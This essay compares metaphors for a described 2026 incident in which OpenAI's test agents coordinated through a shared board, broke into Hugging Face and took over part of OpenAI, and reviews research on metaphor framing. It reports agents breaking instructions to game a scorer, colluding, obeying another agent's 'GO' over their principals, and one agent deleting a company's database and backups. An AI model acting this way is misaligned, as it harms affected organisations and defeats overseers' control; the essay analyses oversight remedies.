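For *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report about rising crime in an invented city. All the reports gave the same crime figures, but some described crime as a wild beast preying on the city and others as a virus infecting it. When asked what the city should do, 74% of the students who had read about a beast mainly suggested enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56% of those who had read about a virus. The rest mostly suggested reforms, such as better schools.

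The researchers had also asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. Everyone wanted to catch the beast and then kill or cage it, and they wanted to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. The students seem to have carried some of this thinking over to crime.

In a second experiment the two reports differed by a single word, "beast" or "virus", and the gap was about the same (71% to 54%). In later experiments people chose a topic to investigate before giving advice. When the metaphor was in the first sentence, 40% of the beast group chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. The effect disappeared when the metaphor was moved to the last sentence. In the first experiment, only 3% said the metaphor had influenced them, and most of the others cited the crime figures.

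On this evidence, someone who first hears AI agents compared to dinosaurs might think of cages without knowing why. But other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result.

### A smaller effect

In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), people chose from five ready-made policies instead of writing their own. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) followed this up with four experiments and added a neutral report that called crime "a problem". None of the four found an effect of the metaphor. In the largest, 1,026 people received scores from 0 (their top two policies were both reforms) to 2 (both were enforcement). The average was 1.05 for people who read "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". In the two experiments that measured opinions beforehand, reading about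 crime made people keener on enforcement whichever word the report used.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch, as closer to reform than to enforcement. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated it 59 in 2011 but 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined data from Steen's largest experiment with their own new data and counted neighbourhood watch as a reform. With this change, 34.0% of the beast group chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of the virus group. Under the old classification, the virus group had appeared to favour enforcement more.

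The new ratings are a good reason to reclassify the policy, but a result that reverses when one answer changes category is fragile. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a cleaner test, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and better education. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. They report this as statistically significant, but they tested whether more than half of all the answers matched the metaphor. In a direct comparison of the two groups, a gap this big would occur by chance about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

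A German study of 115 people had much the same result. In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) found the expected difference only after they excluded the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally.

So one word probably has some effect, but it looks more like four to eight percentage points than eighteen. In the test with two options, Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points, nearly three times as much as the beast and virus groups. These experiments all used a paragraph about crime, on which most people already have opinions. A comparison that people meet repeatedly, on a subject they know little about, might influence them more, but these experiments didn't test that.

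### Tigers, employees and reservoirs

Lawyers and officials often deal with a new technology by asking which familiar thing it resembles, so a comparison may matter to them even if it barely sways a newspaper reader. Matthijs Maas, of the Institute for Law & AI, makes this argument in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023). He thinks metaphors play a role in a technology's invention, research on its effects, the regulatory agenda and the laws themselves. According to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025), he lists 55 analogies for AI and sorts them into five groups by the aspect of AI they emphasise.

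The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives some of Maas's examples of metaphors for AI: a "critical strategic asset", a "generally enabling technology", "our creation" and an "agent". Maas considers none of these strictly right or wrong. But an official who sees AI as a strategic asset will probably want to keep it from rivals, while one who sees it as an enabling technology will want more businesses to use it.

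The choice of comparison could matter most for liability. In English and American law, the keeper of a wild animal is generally liable for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. If a judge treated an AI agent like a tiger, careful sandboxing would not be a defense for its developer. If the judge treated it like an employee, its employer would be liable for what it did as part of the job. If the judge treated it like an ordinary tool, the victim might have to prove a defect or carelessness.

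Whether something "escaped" can decide a legal case. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held a mill owner liable for a flood from his reservoir, under a rule about dangerous things that escape from someone's land. In 1947 it refused to apply the rule to an explosion that injured an inspector inside a munitions factory, because nothing had escaped. A court that applied this reasoning to the July agents would have to decide whether anything had left OpenAI. California's suit doesn't raise that question because it relies on laws about business practices.

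### Three civilisations

The comparison that reached the most people came from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026) tells the story as three secret civilisations. The first lasted from May until OpenAI cleared its messages in early July, the second broke into Hugging Face, and the third took over part of OpenAI. Patel compares the founder of the main message board to Philip of Macedon and the founder's successor to Alexander the Great.

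This comparison captures more than a pack of raptors does, because a civilisation divides labour, keeps records and has knowledge that outlives the people who discovered it. But unlike Alexander, who commanded an army, the successor could only make requests. A civilisation also feeds itself and raises its own children, whereas OpenAI launched every one of these agents, paid for their computing and could stop them at any time.

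The remedy is unclear too. People deal with foreign civilisations through treaties, trade or war, and none of these is much use to a company that needs to fix its test environment.

### Giddy with excitement

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, called Patel's essay "dangerously misleading", and Marcus (2026) reprints the core of Seth's argument in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth objects to phrases such as "giddy with excitement" and to the idea that agents die because, he says, agents experience nothing and were never alive. He thinks such language distracts people from OpenAI's lax sandboxing, leads them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. Marcus agrees, and also quotes the investor Jared Kubin, who mocked the word "civilizations" because the agents had only written files and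 folder names to a shared drive.

The mathematician Ann Dooms is more worried about who benefits from human-like language. In an article for the Brussels university VUB, she argues that it shields OpenAI's technical blunders from scrutiny and even wins the company admiration, and that OpenAI encouraged this by reporting that its models had "gone rogue". Christian Catalini, an economist quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, blames the race between AI companies, which gives them a reason to neglect security.

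Seth's objection is strongest where it concerns feelings. A model trained on human writing may produce "OH MY GOD" whether or not it feels anything, so the phrase is poor evidence of excitement. But the evidence doesn't justify his confidence that agents experience nothing, since researchers disagree about what consciousness requires.

He is less convincing when he objects to "assume" and "figure out". He compares agents to water running down a slope, but agents, unlike water, can change course after reading a note. Many of the agents' experiments make sense only if you know what they expected the scorer to do. Seth's claim that agents do what their code tells them to do is also misleading, because nobody wrote a model's behaviour out as code. Newport's phrase "prompt loop" avoids the human associations but does little to explain why one loop would ask another for a file.

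Patel answered his critics in an addendum, which Gizmodo quotes. He said he would call an alien species that behaved like this a civilisation, and added, "I don't see the value in refusing to use the language of intention". This is a good defence of words like "plan" and "coordinate", but not of "giddy". The alien example also doesn't support "civilisation" very well, because we would assume that the aliens had organised and supported themselves without help from a company.

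The charge that such language hides OpenAI's mistakes doesn't fit Patel's essay well either, since he calls AI training "kinda sloppy" and suggests that OpenAI was lazy about its scorer. The charge may be fairer when applied to OpenAI's own account, because the company gains if readers blame the models. The engineer Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, would prefer the dry style of an air-crash report. That seems sensible, though crash investigators also describe what the pilots believed when it helps explain what they did.

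Two philosophers at Google DeepMind disagree about describing AI systems in human terms, according to Hurley's *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (2026). Atoosa Kasirzadeh wants researchers to drop loaded terms like "suicide", while Henry Shevlin warns that "insufficient anthropomorphism" leads people to expect AI systems to be more passive and less clever than they are. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the programmer Goedecke similarly argues that treating AI systems as human-like is the better way to predict what they will do. His claim is testable, and a prediction can succeed whether or not the agent feels anything. People also predict what companies will do by attributing goals to them, without thinking that companies have feelings.

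### Walter Mitty

The writer Venkatesh Rao, in an AI-assisted section of his newsletter, thinks that both sides let a story run ahead of the evidence, which he calls "narrative overcompletion". He compares it to James Thurber's Walter Mitty, a timid man who passes a real hospital and imagines himself as a great surgeon. In the same way, notes that outlast their authors really do resemble an inheritance, but Patel adds kings, excitement and death.

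Rao thinks the sceptics make the opposite mistake when they find ordinary security holes and conclude that the whole incident was ordinary. He points out that ants lay their trails with chemicals, but a trail is more than a chemical spill. He also sees the agents as Mittys. They read a real description of the scoring, imagined a scorer that inspected their every step, and organised hundreds of experiments around that imagined scorer.

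Rao suggests separating three claims that the word "civilisation" runs together:

- **Planning:** the agents clearly worked out their own methods.
- **Organisation:** they arranged their own cooperation to a considerable extent.
- **Goals:** nobody has shown that they invented an ultimate aim of their own.

This is the most useful idea in the dispute, because each claim needs different evidence. Rao also wants experiments in which the rival accounts predict different results. For example, researchers could change what an agent writes to itself, keep everything else roughly the same, and see whether the agent acts differently.

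The Jurassic Park analogy can mislead in the same way as Patel's comparison to civilisations. AI systems do resemble the park in having a property nobody planned, but the story also brings in cunning predators and an arrogant owner. Andy Hall, a researcher at Anthropic whom Hurley quotes, wrote of agents "throwing their digital bodies against electric wires", which sounds more like Muldoon's raptors than like programs leaving one another notes.

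### An office with its own rules

Alex Salkever, who edits for the Linux Foundation and its Agentic AI Foundation, calls the group of agents "something resembling a machine institution", citing its shared memory, divided labour, norms and pressure to conform. His best comparison likens the message board to a private chat that employees set up to discuss how work really gets done, including which rules to break. One agent, which apparently found the chatter distracting, put "zzz" into the name of some shared material so that it would sort to the bottom of the alphabetical list.

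This comparison explains more of what happened in July than the raptors do. Offices have informal leaders whom nobody appointed, and newcomers pick up habits from people who have since left. Colleagues can also talk one another into a false belief and then spend months acting on it. None of this requires the office to have a mind of its own. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar proposal to see the models themselves as social technologies, which give access to information as libraries do and reshape it as markets and bureaucracies do.

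The comparison also works for OpenAI's staff. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA's engineers kept finding damage to the seals on the space shuttle's boosters and came to accept it because each flight returned safely. She called this the "normalization of deviance". OpenAI did something a little like this in early July. After finding that agents had taken control of the shared service, it repaired the service and went ahead with its hacking tests within days. Some agents also treated breaking in as normal because others were doing it.

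The July group was still much looser than most institutions. It had no fixed membership, and many members had never heard of it a few hours earlier. In that respect it was more like a crowd, which people join because others have. But a crowd keeps no files, so the comparison doesn't explain how agents could use the work of agents that had already stopped.

### A wish granted too literally

Raghavan and Schneier compare agents to genies, which grant a wish as stated rather than as intended. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then his food and his daughter did. Raghavan and Schneier propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. A test that records only whether an agent finished its task would miss this drift. In one of their examples, an agent ran into a problem during a routine job in April and deleted a company's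 database and all its backups.

The genie comparison explains goals much better than the dinosaur one, because an agent, unlike a dinosaur, acts on a task a person gave it. But it fits the events of July awkwardly. OpenAI's instructions allowed only the intended method, so a literal-minded genie would have used it, whereas the agents violated both the wording and the intent of the instructions.

The comparison fits better if the wish stands for the score used in training. OpenAI wanted models that finish hard tasks honestly, but training rewards whatever earns a high score. Dooms's remedy, a better reward function, applies to this version of the comparison and might have produced agents less inclined to cheat. A stricter scorer in July would not have helped, because the agents already believed the scorer was strict.

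A reader of Schneier's blog objected that Midas could have wished for the rocks he touched to turn to gold, and that people could tell an agent not to do anything unreasonable. But nobody can list every unreasonable thing in advance. Raghavan and Schneier don't expect much from better wording. They say that laws, unions, standards, courts and public opinion shaped earlier technologies, usually after avoidable harm.

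### An employee who might be compromised

In Jurassic Park, the character who has legitimate access and does terrible damage without leaving the building is the programmer rather than a dinosaur. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive argued that a company should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider, who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's control. He also said that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

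An insider doesn't need to escape, so the comparison fits July well, when the agents did their damage from OpenAI's own computers. It also suggests precautions that companies already know how to take, such as giving each employee only the access the job requires and keeping records that the employee can't alter. The idea can be sound even though Nadella's company sells security software and stands to gain from it.

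The insider comparison is also useful because someone else can compromise an insider. Rao describes an agent that recognised the attack as unauthorised harm but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a deadline, which it took as authorisation. Employees who obey a stranger's message in this way are a familiar security problem.

But companies usually worry about one or two bad insiders, not 1,200 nearly identical ones who have found a way to communicate with each other. Nedry also had a grudge and a buyer, whereas the agents were trying to do well on OpenAI's own test. And being able to stop an agent helps only if someone knows it needs to be stopped.

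### The swarm in *Prey*

Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) looks much closer to the incident. A company called Xymos has designed microscopic robots to work together in swarms as a flying camera for the US military, but has lost control of them in the Nevada desert. A manager blames a missing air filter for letting them out of the factory. The swarms reproduce, learn and start to hunt.

The narrator, a programmer named Jack Forman, recognises some of the software because his old team wrote it. The agents in the team's programs used to lose track of their goals, so the programmers copied the way predators pursue prey. This is a better parallel for what happened in July than anything in *Jurassic Park*. OpenAI trained its model to be persistent because it wanted agents that wouldn't give up on hard tasks, and that persistence probably helped lead the agents to the message board.

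*Prey* is less helpful on how the agents organised themselves. Crichton's robots work like the termites he describes, which build a mound with no leader or plan, each following simple rules. One robot alone can do almost nothing, whereas each July agent was a capable hacker that could explain its plan in English and give part of it to another agent. The robots also breed and evolve, as an invasive species might, but OpenAI started all of its agents.

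Forman's side wins with fire and a virus that kills the bacteria used to make the robots. Cutting off what a swarm depends on is also sound advice for dealing with AI agents, and it is easier to follow because a developer can turn off its own computers.

### Comparing the remedies

| Comparison | Unplanned property | Goals | Hierarchy | Shared memory | Developer's responsibility | Remedy it suggests |
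|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic Park | Yes | Animal urges, not assigned tasks | Dominance only | No | Yes, through Hammond | Stronger fences, or not building |
| Civilisation | Yes | Yes, but implies too much independence | Yes, but overstated | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Institution | Yes, as informal habits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Supervision of groups |
| Genie | Yes, in the means it uses | Yes | No | No | Partly, since the wisher also gets the blame | Clearer tasks; its authors add laws and courts |
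| Insider | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes, as the employer | Limited access and a way to stop the agent |
| *Prey* | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, through learning and evolution | Yes | Not releasing machines that reproduce |

The institution comparison best describes the group's behaviour, while the insider comparison is better for thinking about what the operator should have controlled. Since a single metaphor seems to influence people only slightly, a developer can use both.

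Most of the remedies would have done some good in July. Stronger fences would have helped a great deal, because the agents could leave notes only on a service that failed to keep its users apart. Not building the agents would have prevented the attack, but it would also rule out useful groups of agents, such as the one that searched DNA for new enzymes.

Clearer wording would probably have achieved little, since OpenAI had already told the agents which method to use. But if OpenAI had removed the impossible tasks, or given agents credit for reporting them, many agents would have had much less reason to look for a way around the rules.

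Supervising the group might have stopped it within hours. The board was busy almost from the start, and someone assigned to watch for contact between agents would not have needed to understand the messages to know that something was wrong.

Legal liability works less directly, by giving a company a financial reason to adopt the other remedies. It depends on the victim knowing whom to sue, and when Hugging Face announced the break-in, it could not name OpenAI.
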